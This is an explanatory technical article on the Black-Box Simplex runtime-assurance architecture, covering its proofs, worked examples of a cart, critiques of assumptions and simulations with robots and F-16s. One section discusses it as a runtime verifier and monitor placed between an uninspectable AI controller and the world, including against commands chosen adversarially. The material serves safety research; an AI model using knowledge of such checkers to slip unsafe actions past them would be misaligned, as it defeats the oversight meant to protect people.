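# The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for runtime assurance of autonomous controllers

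## How the architecture works

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture is a design for the control software of robots, aircraft and other machines whose mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment. It keeps the machine within its safety limits using two controllers that need not be proved correct, one to carry out the mission and one to plan how to return to safety. A third component, which engineers must be able to trust, checks each proposed command together with a plan for staying safe afterwards, and saves the last plan that passed.

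Usama Mehmood, Stanley Bak, Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller of Stony Brook University posted the method as a preprint in February 2021. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues also described it that year in a two-page workshop paper, *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*. (A CPS, or cyber-physical system, is a computer coupled to physical machinery.) Sanaz Sheikhi joined them for the peer-reviewed paper *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, which appeared at the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2022. A longer version by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, appeared in the June 2025 issue of the journal *Innovations in Systems and Software Engineering*. It adds a way for some machines in a group to follow their backup plans while the others carry on.

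### Runtime assurance and classic Simplex

Runtime assurance means checking a machine's control commands while it operates and overriding the dangerous ones. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error often call the overriding component a shield. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, a 2013 report for the US Air Force, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues write that the fallback mechanism must reliably detect potential problems and then invoke a recovery that keeps the system safe, with reduced performance if necessary. Engineers can then rely less on testing the complicated part of the software before release. Such testing cannot cover every possible situation for software that adapts or learns.

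One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, flies on the F-16. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which the unverified controller was a student pilot, who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

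The Simplex architecture, a well-known form of runtime assurance, began as a way to replace software in running systems. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (1996) presented it as a way to handle upgrades from commercial suppliers, which inevitably introduce some bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

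Classic Simplex uses three software components to control a *plant*, the physical system. The *advanced controller* carries out the mission using whatever technique performs best, and it is unverified. The *baseline controller* is a simpler, verified backup. The *decision module*, also verified, passes along the advanced controller's commands until one would put the plant in a state from which the baseline controller could not recover it, and then switches to the baseline controller. According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the Boeing 777 has much the same arrangement. Its normal controller is new and complex, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

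Lui Sha, who had set out the principle in a 2001 article, explains it with a sorting example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one. The system runs the fast program and checks that the output is sorted, which is quick. If the output is late or wrong, the system runs the slow program instead. Control commands are harder to check, Sha points out, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Classic Simplex therefore checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command if the baseline controller could still take over from there.

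### Why the next state is not enough

For anything with inertia, it is too late to block a command only when the very next state breaks a safety limit, though this rule would take less computation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking will stop it in time.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a toy cart on a straight track. The cart has position p and speed v, and in each time step

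p' = p + v,  v' = v + a,

where the command a is an acceleration between −2 and 2. A wall stands at 20, so p must stay below 20. Suppose the cart is at position 4 with speed 6, written (4, 6), and the advanced controller outputs +2. The next state is (10, 8), well short of the wall, so a next-state check passes the command. Full braking from there leads to (18, 6), which is still within the limit. The position after that is 24, whatever the command. The check first fails at (18, 6), when no available command can prevent the crash.

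A verified baseline controller for this cart is simple to write because it only has to brake as hard as possible until the speed is zero. When the speed v is an even number, the cart needs v(v + 2)/4 units of track to stop, so a classic decision module could pass any command whose next state (p, v) satisfies p + v(v + 2)/4 < 20. The state (10, 8) fails this test because the sum is 30, so the module would switch to braking one step earlier, at (4, 6), while the cart can still stop in time.

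Few real machines have such a formula. If the plant's dynamics and limits are both linear, engineers can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Sheikhi and colleagues write that no direct method exists when the dynamics or limits are nonlinear. The hard part is finding a region of states that the plant never leaves while the baseline controller runs it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the methods for finding such regions generally do not scale to complex plants with many state variables. These methods may also return a region far smaller than the true one, in which case the baseline controller takes over unnecessarily.

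The difficulty persists in current work. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put classic Simplex around neural-network controllers and had to design a separate switching rule for each machine. They could calculate a region of stability for a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, but they used a safety envelope for a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They recommend a safety envelope when it is hard to write equations that cover the unsafe situations.

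Requiring a verified baseline also excludes some controllers that often work well, because they are very hard to prove safe in advance. Examples are neural networks and model-predictive control, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over a fixed period into the future.

### What the black-box version changes

Black-Box Simplex does not require the fallback controller to be verified, so that controller may be wrong. While the machine is running, the decision module verifies each command sequence before storing it.

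The fallback controller, here called the *lookahead baseline controller*, takes the advanced controller's current command and outputs a sequence of commands that begins with it and should bring the plant to a state where staying safe is easy. The decision module, which never composes commands itself, tests the sequence. If the sequence passes, the module sends the advanced controller's command to the plant and stores the remaining commands as the new backup plan. If it fails, the module uses the backup plan it had stored before.

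In a way, this carries Sha's sorting example over to control systems. A single command is hard to judge, but if it comes with a complete plan, a computer can simulate that plan to the end. Unlike the sorting system, which keeps a verified slow program in reserve, Black-Box Simplex falls back only on the last output that passed the test.

The decision module must examine a whole sequence of future states in every cycle, and do so quickly. In classic Simplex, it may only have to compare the current state with a region that engineers worked out beforehand. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as the main tradeoff of the design. It avoids a difficult proof about the controllers but requires a fast checker, which they concede is not easy to build either.

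A lookahead baseline controller need not be difficult to build. Model-predictive control already produces command sequences. Engineers can also use an ordinary controller, which outputs one command at a time, by running it against a model of the plant, feeding it the simulated next state and repeating. Sheikhi and colleagues keep the two unverified controllers separate, rather than merging them, so that one can be devoted to progress and the other to safe backup plans. Mehmood and colleagues add that the separation allows off-the-shelf controllers for either role.

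### The definitions

Time advances in discrete steps, and the plant follows the model

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i), w(i)),

where x(i) is the state at step i, u(i) is the command and w(i) is a disturbance from the environment, such as a gust of wind, which may take any value in a known set. The cart's state is the pair (p, v), its command is a, and it has no disturbance.

An *admissible state* satisfies all safety properties and physical limits. A *permanently safe command sequence* keeps every future state admissible, whatever the disturbances, when the plant executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. From (0, 4), the sequence [−2, −2, 0] is permanently safe because the cart moves to 4, then to 6, and stays there while the zero repeats. Without the final zero, the cart would repeat −2 and reverse away from the wall at increasing speed. The definition covers only the properties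 and limits that the designers specify, so [−2, −2] would also count as permanently safe if "p below 20" were the only limit.

Repeating the last command also allows a finite check to cover an unlimited future, provided the plan ends in a safe state. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest end states such as a car stopped at the roadside, a drone at an emergency landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft flying non-intersecting circles.

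A *recoverable command* is a command after which a permanently safe command sequence still exists. At (4, 6) the command +2 is not recoverable, because the cart would then pass 20 even under full braking. Recoverability depends on the plant and its limits, not on whether the lookahead baseline controller finds the sequence.

A *correct decision module* accepts only permanently safe command sequences, and an *optimal* one accepts all of them. A module that rejects everything is still correct, so Sheikhi and colleagues also want *transparency*, meaning that the advanced controller keeps full control when all components perform well.

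If the plant has no uncertainty, the module can test a sequence by simulating it. Otherwise it needs *reachability analysis*, which computes a set that contains every state the system could enter, given bounded uncertainty. Suppose the cart's speed is exactly 4 and its sensor measures its position as 10, with an error of up to 1 in either direction. The sequence [−1, −2, −1, 0] then stops the cart between 17 and 19, so the module can accept it. If the error could be up to 2, the range would be 16 to 20, and the module would have to reject the sequence.

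### One cycle, and three cycles of the cart

The process needs a first plan, a command sequence that is permanently safe from the starting state, and the safety theorem assumes that one is available. Sheikhi and colleagues expect this plan to be much easier to supply than a classic baseline controller, which must handle every state that the advanced controller may reach. The cart starts at (0, 4) with [−2, −2, 0] stored as its first plan. Each cycle then has five steps.

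1. The advanced controller reads the state x(i) and outputs one command, z(i).
2. The lookahead baseline controller outputs a sequence t(i) whose first command is z(i).
3. The decision module tests t(i) from the state x(i). If t(i) passes, it replaces the stored sequence s(i); if not, s(i) stays.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the sequence it now holds to the plant and removes that command from the store. If only one command is left, it stays there, so that the module can repeat it.
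5. The plant moves to x(i+1) under that command and whatever disturbance occurs.

In its first three cycles the cart goes through an acceptance, a rejection and a return of control.

| State (p, v) | Proposed sequence | Predicted positions | Decision | Command applied | Left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | [+2, −2, −2, −2, 0] | 4, 10, 14, 16, 16 | accept | +2 | [−2, −2, −2, 0] |
| (4, 6) | [+2, −2, −2, −2, −2, 0] | 10, 18, 24 | reject | −2 | [−2, −2, 0] |
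| (10, 4) | [−1, −2, −1, 0] | 14, 17, 18, 18 | accept | −1 | [−2, −1, 0] |

In the first cycle, the cart applies the acceleration the advanced controller proposes, because the plan that starts with it stops the cart at 16. The cart will carry out the rest of that plan only if no acceptable new plan replaces it.

That happens at the next step. At (4, 6) the advanced controller outputs +2 again, and the proposed sequence would drive the cart into the wall, so the decision module applies the −2 left over from the first cycle. The module needs no new calculation to establish that this is safe, because the stored sequence passed its test one step earlier, the cart has moved as the model predicted, and the remaining commands still bring it to rest at 16.

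The error in this example came from the advanced controller, but it can also come from the lookahead baseline controller. Suppose that at (10, 4), where −1 is a good command, the lookahead baseline controller had proposed [−1, 0]. The cart would continue at speed 3 from 14 through 17 to 20. The decision module would reject the sequence and apply the stored −2. If no acceptable plan followed, the cart would stop at 16 instead of 18, so the error would reduce the cart's progress without making it unsafe.

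If the check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and continues with the stored sequence, as it would after a rejection. A controller may also produce nothing, for instance because it is stuck in an endless loop. Sheikhi and colleagues propose a time limit for this, after which the module assumes a default sequence. They also suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them cannot bring down the decision module's operating system. Even if every later check timed out, the cart would brake, stop and stay where it was. A machine that does this often is safe but not very useful, and Sheikhi and colleagues say that the architecture does not suit systems with frequent timeouts.

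Control returns to the advanced controller as soon as a new sequence passes, however many have failed before it. Sheikhi and colleagues call this reverse switching. The cart does it in the third cycle, when the advanced controller outputs −1 and the plan that accompanies that command stops at 18. The F-16 system instead holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Immediate return gives the mission more time under the advanced controller, but it can also make the commands jump back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues, writing about Simplex systems generally, warn that such chatter can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. The remedies they mention include hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for switching away and switching back, and gradually blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary.

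## What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* proves two theorems about the architecture. The safety theorem shows that the machine stays within its limits whatever its controllers output. The transparency theorem shows that the advanced controller keeps full control when every component performs well. Both proofs are a few lines long, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

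### The safety theorem

Suppose the machine starts in state x(0) and its decision module already stores a sequence s(0) that is permanently safe from that state. If the decision module is correct, every state the machine enters will be admissible, whatever the advanced controller and the lookahead baseline controller output.

The proof shows by induction on the time step that, at the start of every step i, the stored sequence s(i) is permanently safe from the current state x(i). This is true at step 0 by assumption. Suppose it is true at step i. The module either keeps s(i) or replaces it with the proposed sequence t(i), and a correct module accepts t(i) only if it is also permanently safe from x(i), so the module holds a permanently safe sequence in both cases. It then sends the first command to the plant. Since the whole sequence was safe against every possible disturbance, the rest of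 it is permanently safe from whatever state x(i+1) the plant reaches, so the claim is true at step i+1. A sequence can be permanently safe only if its starting state is admissible, so the plant never enters an inadmissible state.

This argument holds however the controllers work, even if they output random numbers or commands that an enemy chose to cause a crash. This is why the method interests people who worry about AI systems that nobody can inspect.

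A system can also easily satisfy the theorem without being useful. A decision module that rejects every proposal still counts as correct, but with such a module the cart from the earlier example would carry out its first plan, stop at position 6 and stay there permanently.

### The transparency theorem

The transparency theorem rules out that kind of module. It has three conditions:

1. In every state that the machine encounters, the advanced controller's command is recoverable.
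2. The lookahead baseline controller is optimal: whenever some permanently safe sequence begins with the advanced controller's command, it outputs such a sequence.
3. The decision module is optimal, so it accepts every permanently safe sequence and no others.

If all three hold, the command that reaches the plant at every step is the advanced controller's.

The proof is the same for every step i. The advanced controller outputs z(i), which is recoverable, so at least one permanently safe sequence begins with z(i). The lookahead baseline controller therefore outputs such a sequence, though perhaps a different one. The decision module accepts it and sends its first command, z(i), to the plant. Sheikhi and colleagues also assume that a permanently safe sequence exists at the first step. This rules out starting in an inadmissible state, which recoverability alone does not, because it concerns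 only the states after a command.

Few real machines will fully meet these conditions. Numerical optimisers can miss a safe plan, and reachability analysis usually overestimates the set of states the machine can reach, so it rejects some safe plans. But the proof still holds if, in the states the machine actually visits, the lookahead baseline controller finds a safe plan and the decision module recognises it as safe.

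### Where the safety assumptions can fail

If the machine starts at rest, the easiest assumption to meet is that it has a safe initial plan. In the 2022 paper, the simulated robots begin with "zero acceleration for all", and the aircraft, which cannot stop, begin with a plan to fly clockwise circles forever. An operator who switched the system on mid-manoeuvre would need a plan that was safe from that state.

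The model's accuracy matters more. Suppose the track is wet and the cart's brakes deliver only half the deceleration the model predicts. At (0, 4) the decision module accepts [+2, −2, −2, −2, 0], which should stop the cart at 16. The cart moves to (4, 6), the module rejects the advanced controller's next command, and the stored braking begins. The cart should now reach (10, 4), but it reaches (10, 5). Even if it brakes continuously from there, it will pass through 15 and 19 and hit the wall at 20. The decision module followed its rules, but the induction failed because the rest of the plan was safe only from the state the model predicted.

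Sheikhi and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, since traditional control theory also requires one. This comparison slightly understates the burden, because a classic baseline controller reacts to the measured state and can correct some model errors as they appear. A stored sequence cannot do this, so Black-Box Simplex corrects for such errors only when a new plan, made from the latest measurements, passes the check.

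The proof also assumes that the decision module has the exact state. With noisy sensors, the induction still works as long as the module tests the sequence from a set of states that always includes the true one.

A correct checker needs both bug-free code and a sound rule for deciding that a plan's final state is safe forever, because a computer can simulate only finitely many steps. Deciding this is simple for a parked car but harder for machines that keep moving, and the rule the researchers used for their simulated robots has a gap.

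Finally, the proofs assume that each cycle is instantaneous, so the plant is still in state x(i) when the command checked from x(i) takes effect. Cutting off a slow check is safe, but a real plant moves while the computer works. In the aircraft simulations, a cycle lasts two seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 807 feet per second covers about 1,600 feet. On a real aircraft, the module would have to start early and check the plan from the state the aircraft will be in when the command takes effect.

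### One backup plan or several

The definition of a recoverable command is ambiguous when there are disturbances. The analysis here is original and does not come from the published papers. They call a command u recoverable in state x if there exists a permanently safe sequence from the next state "for every choice of disturbance". This could mean either of two things:

- **One plan for all disturbances:** there is a sequence s such that, for every w, s is permanently safe from f(x, u, w).
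- **A plan for each disturbance:** for every w, there is a sequence s, which may depend on w, that is permanently safe from f(x, u, w).

The transparency proof goes from "z(i) is recoverable" to "a permanently safe sequence begins with z(i)". This step requires a single sequence that is safe under every possible disturbance, because the sequence must be fixed before the disturbance is known.

A variation on the cart shows what goes wrong otherwise. A long track has a wall at each end and a patch of ice in the middle, and crossing the ice changes the cart's speed by either +1 or −1. A cart that coasts onto the ice at speed 4 leaves it at speed 3 or 5. The sequence [−2, −1, 0] stops it from speed 3, and [−2, −2, −1, 0] stops it from speed 5. A safe plan exists in each case, but no single plan works for both. Under identical commands the two possible speeds always differ by 2, so the two possible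 positions move apart by 2 in every step, and eventually one of them is beyond a wall.

If recoverable means that each disturbance has its own plan, coasting onto the ice is recoverable. But no permanently safe sequence begins with coasting, so the decision module must reject the command, and the theorem is false. If recoverable means that one plan works for all disturbances, the theorem is true but places a stricter requirement on the advanced controller, which must avoid any command after which the right response depends on how the ice affected the machine. In practice, the machine would stop before the ice, although it could have measured its speed on the far side and braked accordingly. The safety theorem holds under either definition because it does not use recoverability.

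### Disturbances that never stop

On the ice, the disturbance happened once. Fixed plans have a worse problem when disturbances continue forever, as this second original calculation shows. Take two robots that are moving apart at a speed of 0.4, with a backup plan that ends in zero acceleration. Suppose that in each step a disturbance can change each robot's velocity by up to 0.02, the range that the 2022 paper used in a reachability test of 12 steps. If every disturbance pushes the robots towards each other, their speed of separation falls by 0.04 per step:

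0.4 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 10 steps.

After 10 steps they stop moving apart. After 21 steps, or about six seconds at the paper's time step of 0.3 seconds, the gap is back to its original size, and it keeps shrinking, faster and faster, until they collide.

Separating faster only postpones this. The robots' speed limit is 2, so they can move apart at a speed of at most 4, and the disturbances can cancel that in 100 steps. Ending the plan with a constant outward acceleration would not help either, because the robots would eventually exceed the speed limit. No fixed plan is permanently safe under these disturbances, so a correct decision module would have to reject every proposal, and the safety theorem would have no first plan to start from.

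The problem affects machines that must keep moving or balancing. A parked car with its brakes on does not have it, because small disturbances do not move the car.

Sheikhi and colleagues mention two techniques from control theory that could help, though they propose them as general ways to establish permanent safety. One is to compute a forward invariant set, a region that the plant never leaves once inside. The other is to use a locally stable controller, which holds the plant near a resting point if it starts close enough. Engineers can prove this stability by approximating the plant with linear equations near that point, and calculate a conservative estimate of the region where the controller works. The backup plan then only has to bring the plant into that region. Sheikhi and colleagues advise against using the locally stable controller as the whole backup, since the plant could then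 never leave the region, which may be small.

To resist endless disturbances, these techniques need a controller that reacts to measurements, but the papers define a permanently safe command sequence as a fixed list. Designers could widen the definition to let a plan end by handing over to such a controller, and the induction would still work. But they would have to verify that controller in advance, which would bring back a small part of classic Simplex.

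### The argument for advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers want to put a checker of this kind between a powerful AI system and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. In Black-Box Simplex, the plant model is the world model, the admissible states are the safety specification, and the decision module is the verifier.

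Dalrymple (2024) cited the Black-Box Simplex paper as his example of runtime verification in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He suggested that an AI controller could include a verifier fast enough to run in real time, for cases where checking every possibility in advance would take exponential computation. He also wanted a backup policy for when verification failed, with stronger guarantees than the main policy, which is closer to the verified baseline of classic Simplex.

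The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, where the citation had appeared, and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has eight projects worth £22 million, and a planned second round of work on physical systems will not go ahead. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), does not include the Black-Box Simplex paper in its reading list, but it still names a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a possible application.

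Ammann made a more specific case for the method in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Critics had argued that guarantees would be feasible only over short periods, which would make them of little use. She answered that short periods are enough with Black-Box Simplex. The verifier only has to confirm, at least two time steps ahead, that the advanced controller will keep the system in a region from which the baseline controller can recover it. If the system is about to leave that region, the baseline controller takes over.

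This describes classic Simplex better than the black-box version, which has no baseline controller with a known region of recovery. It also understates the task, because whether a state is recoverable depends on the whole future. When the cart is at (4, 6), looking two steps ahead can't show whether another +2 is recoverable, because the cart is still short of the wall at 18. Engineers do that long calculation in advance for classic Simplex, but in the black-box version the decision module repeats it every cycle, for a plan that must stay safe forever.

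Part of Ammann's argument still holds. The decision module only has to predict what one command and a backup plan will do to the plant, not what the advanced controller will do later. This is a real advantage when the controller is an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The backup plan may also be much simpler than the mission, if stopping is safe. But it is not obvious what a permanently safe plan would be for balancing an electricity grid, one of the programme's original examples, because demand fluctuates constantly and operators cannot just switch everything off.

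Ammann also suggests that the architecture makes specifying safety easier, because the verifier checks the advanced controller for recoverability rather than safety. A specification is still needed, since a state is recoverable only if the system can remain within the admissible states afterwards, and someone has to define those states.

### Proofs about models and the real world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) raised a broader objection. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. At best, he wrote, they can cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that certain kinds of bug could not make it fail, but by one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars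 missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Dickson added that even a good model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that this data is often the hardest and most expensive thing to obtain.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model but replies that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be reliable without complete data, and it is enough if the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50. In Black-Box Simplex, designers can add caution by enlarging the set of possible disturbances. A larger set covers more of what might happen, but fewer plans pass. If the set has to be so large that no plan passes, the machine is safe but useless, or has no safe first plan at all. Whether the set can cover enough disturbances and still let useful plans pass depends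 on the machine. Ammann limits the approach to fields with solid scientific understanding and little chaotic behaviour, and does not recommend it for chatbots. Dickson's most difficult cases, such as predicting what a new virus would do to a human body, are much harder to model than a robot on a flat floor.

Even a small chance of model error in each step weakens a safety guarantee over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A policy proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, which is five minutes at the robots' rate of one step every 0.3 seconds. A guarantee of permanent safety therefore needs either a model whose stated uncertainty contains the truth or a way to detect when it does not.

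Ammann's answer is a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they disagree. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe proposal was drafted, commented on her post that monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. He also called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both sound and informative. His point about monitoring is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model being correct and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

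A more practical difficulty is that the monitor may detect a model error too late. On the wet track, it would have detected the weak brakes at (10, 5), when the speed was 5 instead of 4 and the cart could no longer stop. The stored plan would not have helped, because the decision module had checked it with the same faulty model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their example of a self-driving car, where the backup system has its own model with weaker assumptions about the road. Black-Box Simplex would similarly need a second backup that still works when the first model is wrong, and a monitor that switches to it early enough.

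## What the simulations show

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the architecture on two simulated tasks, one with robots and one with F-16s. In both, the machines start evenly spaced around a circle, and each has to reach the opposite side. If every machine took the direct route, they would all arrive at the centre together.

### Robots crossing a circle

The robots start at rest on a circle of radius 10. In each 0.3-second time step, a command sets every robot's acceleration. Accelerations must stay below 1.5 and speeds below 2. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other.

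The advanced controller and the backup controller both use model-predictive control and plan ten steps ahead. At each step they look for the accelerations that minimise a cost:

- **Advanced controller:** ωₛ Σ 1/|pᵢ − pⱼ|² + ωₜ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|²
- **Backup controller:** ωₛ Σ 1/|pᵢ − pⱼ|² + ω_d Σ (1 − cos θᵢ)

Here pᵢ is robot i's position, rᵢ is its target, and θᵢ is the angle between its velocity and the direction straight out from the centre. The ω's are weights, and both controllers also include a small penalty for hard acceleration. The term they share penalises two robots for being close together. The advanced controller's other term pulls the robots towards their targets, and the backup's pushes them out of the circle.

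Neither cost function rules out a collision, and the optimiser may stop at a poor solution. The researchers reduced the optimiser's iteration limit to produce controllers that made mistakes.

Each proposed plan has one command from the advanced controller, ten from the backup and a final command of zero acceleration. It lasts 3.6 seconds, after which the robots coast in straight lines forever. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if every pair of robots stays at least 1.7 apart throughout and their final straight paths do not cross.

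At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the backup controller proposed a faulty plan, after which two robots' paths would cross. The decision module rejected it and used the plan stored one step earlier, which took all seven robots safely out of the circle. The researchers kept control from returning to the advanced controller, so this run tests the stored plan, not whether the robots can cross the circle.

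A harder run with 12 robots allowed control to return to the advanced controller. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and all 12 robots still reached their targets. The smallest recorded distance between any two was 1.724, just above the required 1.7. However, the simulation records positions only every 0.3 seconds, and two robots approaching each other at full speed move 1.2 units relative to each other in that time. By simple geometry, the true minimum could have been as low as 1.62.

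These runs had no uncertainty. To see how much computing time uncertainty would add, the researchers took one moment from the seven-robot run and computed every state the robots could reach. They used zonotopes, sets that a computer can store as a stretched and rotated box and update quickly when the dynamics are linear. With errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's measured position and velocity, the calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. It took about 2 milliseconds with disturbances at every step instead, and both times are under 1% of a time step.

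That is encouraging, but the timings cover only the calculation of the sets. A full check must also compare the distances between robots and establish what happens after the plan ends. The latter is impossible for a coasting plan if the disturbances never stop. Sensor error also makes plans harder to accept. A velocity error of 0.1 adds 0.36 to the position error over 3.6 seconds, so each robot could be 0.46 from its predicted position. Two robots would then need a predicted distance of about 2.6 at the end of the plan to guarantee an actual distance of at least 1.7. The controllers in this test ignored the uncertainty, and the researchers did not report a complete crossing with uncertainty included.

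### A gap in the printed collision check

Two robots whose final paths do not cross can still collide, because robots have width and can hit each other while passing side by side. Sheikhi and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that such robots will never collide.

Suppose a plan ends with one robot at (0, 0) moving at velocity (1, 0) and another at (10, 1) moving at (−1, 0). They are travelling towards each other on parallel lines, so their paths never cross and the plan passes. Five seconds later they are 1 unit apart, closer than the limit of 1.7 allows.

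Sending the robots outwards does not remove the problem. For example, one robot might start 2 units from the centre and move out at speed 2, while another starts 5 units from the centre and moves out at speed 0.5 in a direction 10 degrees away. Their paths meet only at the centre, which is behind them both, but after two seconds the faster robot draws level with the slower one, about 1 unit away.

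The check can also reject safe plans in which two robots pass through the same point at different times. If one starts at (0, 0) with velocity (1, 0) and the other at (5, −20) with velocity (0, 1), their paths cross at (5, 0). The first robot gets there 15 seconds before the second, and they are always at least 10 units apart.

A sound test asks how close the robots will get. Let p be the position of one robot relative to the other at the end of the plan, and v its relative velocity. They are closest at time

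t* = max(0, −p·v / |v|²),

or at t* = 0 if v is zero. The decision module should accept the plan only if |p + t*v| is at least 1.7 for every pair. In the head-on example, p = (10, 1) and v = (−2, 0), so t* = 5 and the distance is 1, which fails.

Air traffic researchers have used this formula for years. In *Time of Closest Approach in Three-Dimensional Airspace*, Muñoz and Narkawicz (2010) used a computer proof checker to prove that two aircraft flying at constant velocity break their horizontal separation limit at some point if and only if they break it at the time of closest approach. The test also takes little computation, since 12 robots form only 66 pairs.

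A decision module that follows the printed rule can accept a plan that ends in a collision, so it is not correct in the sense the safety theorem requires. The researchers' code may differ from the text, and the flaw may not have affected their runs. Such a plan does harm only if the robots carry it out to its end and keep coasting, and usually a newer plan replaces it first. But the theorem is supposed to cover the case where no newer plan passes the module's check.

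### Rolling back one robot at a time

In the basic design, one dangerous pair of robots is enough to put the whole group on the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues added command blending so that the other robots can carry on.

When a proposed plan fails, the decision module picks a robot and replaces all of its commands with those from the stored plan. It then checks the whole group again, since the robot's new path may get in the way of another robot that was previously safe. If the mixed plan also fails, the module rolls back more robots, one at a time, until a plan passes. In the worst case, it rolls back every robot and ends up with the stored plan, which is already known to be safe.

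The module can choose the robots in any order without affecting safety. In the experiments it picked one of the two robots that were about to collide, to keep the number of rollbacks low. Blending takes more computation, as a group of 13 robots might need 13 checks in one cycle. It also would not suit a task that all the robots must either complete or abandon together.

The researchers compared the two designs with 11 to 16 robots in simulations of 200 steps, or one minute. The success rate is the share of robots that finished at or very near their targets.

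| Robots | Success without blending | Success with blending | Mean final distance from target without blending | Mean final distance with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.67% | 100% | 19.77 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 8.33% | 99.17% | 22.86 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0% | 93.85% | 31.78 | 1.79 |
| 14 | 0% | 87.50% | 29.00 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 0% | 80.00% | 25.15 | 4.12 |
| 16 | 0% | 59.06% | 24.29 | 9.96 |

Without blending, groups of 13 or more robots made no progress towards their targets. The backup plan pushed all the robots outwards, control returned to the advanced controller, the robots converged again, and the module switched to the backup again. If the circle had the same radius as before, each robot started 20 units from its target, so robots in these groups ended further away, on average, than they began. With blending, some robots could get through while others gave way.

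All 12 robots reached their targets in the earlier crossing, but the success rate for 12 robots without blending is 8.33%. Unless the settings differed, the earlier run was not typical.

The paper reports 20 runs for every experiment, but some of the results appear to come from 12. Twenty runs of 11 robots would give 220 robots, and 41.67% of 220 is not a whole number. The figures of 41.67% and 8.33% do fit 5 and 1 successes in 12 runs, if in each run either all the robots succeeded or none did. The printed standard deviations, 51.49 and 28.87, match this exactly. The results with blending fit 20 runs. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, because eight missing runs could not explain the difference between 0% and 93.85%. It matters more that the table omits minimum distances, so it measures progress but not safety.

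### F-16s with an unreliable backup

The aircraft simulation is much more detailed. It models each F-16 with nonlinear equations and 16 state variables, which describe the aircraft's position, speed, rotation, engine lag and low-level flight controls. The decision module chooses commands every two seconds. The advanced controller is an autopilot that flies each aircraft towards a point beyond the opposite side of the circle, with no attempt to avoid the others.

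The backup comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a score for every possible manoeuvre in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. They thinned the table to about 2 gigabytes, which was still too large for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) approximates the thinned table with neural networks, which cut the storage by another factor of 1,000. The networks choose between five instructions: a turn to either side at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to fly as before.

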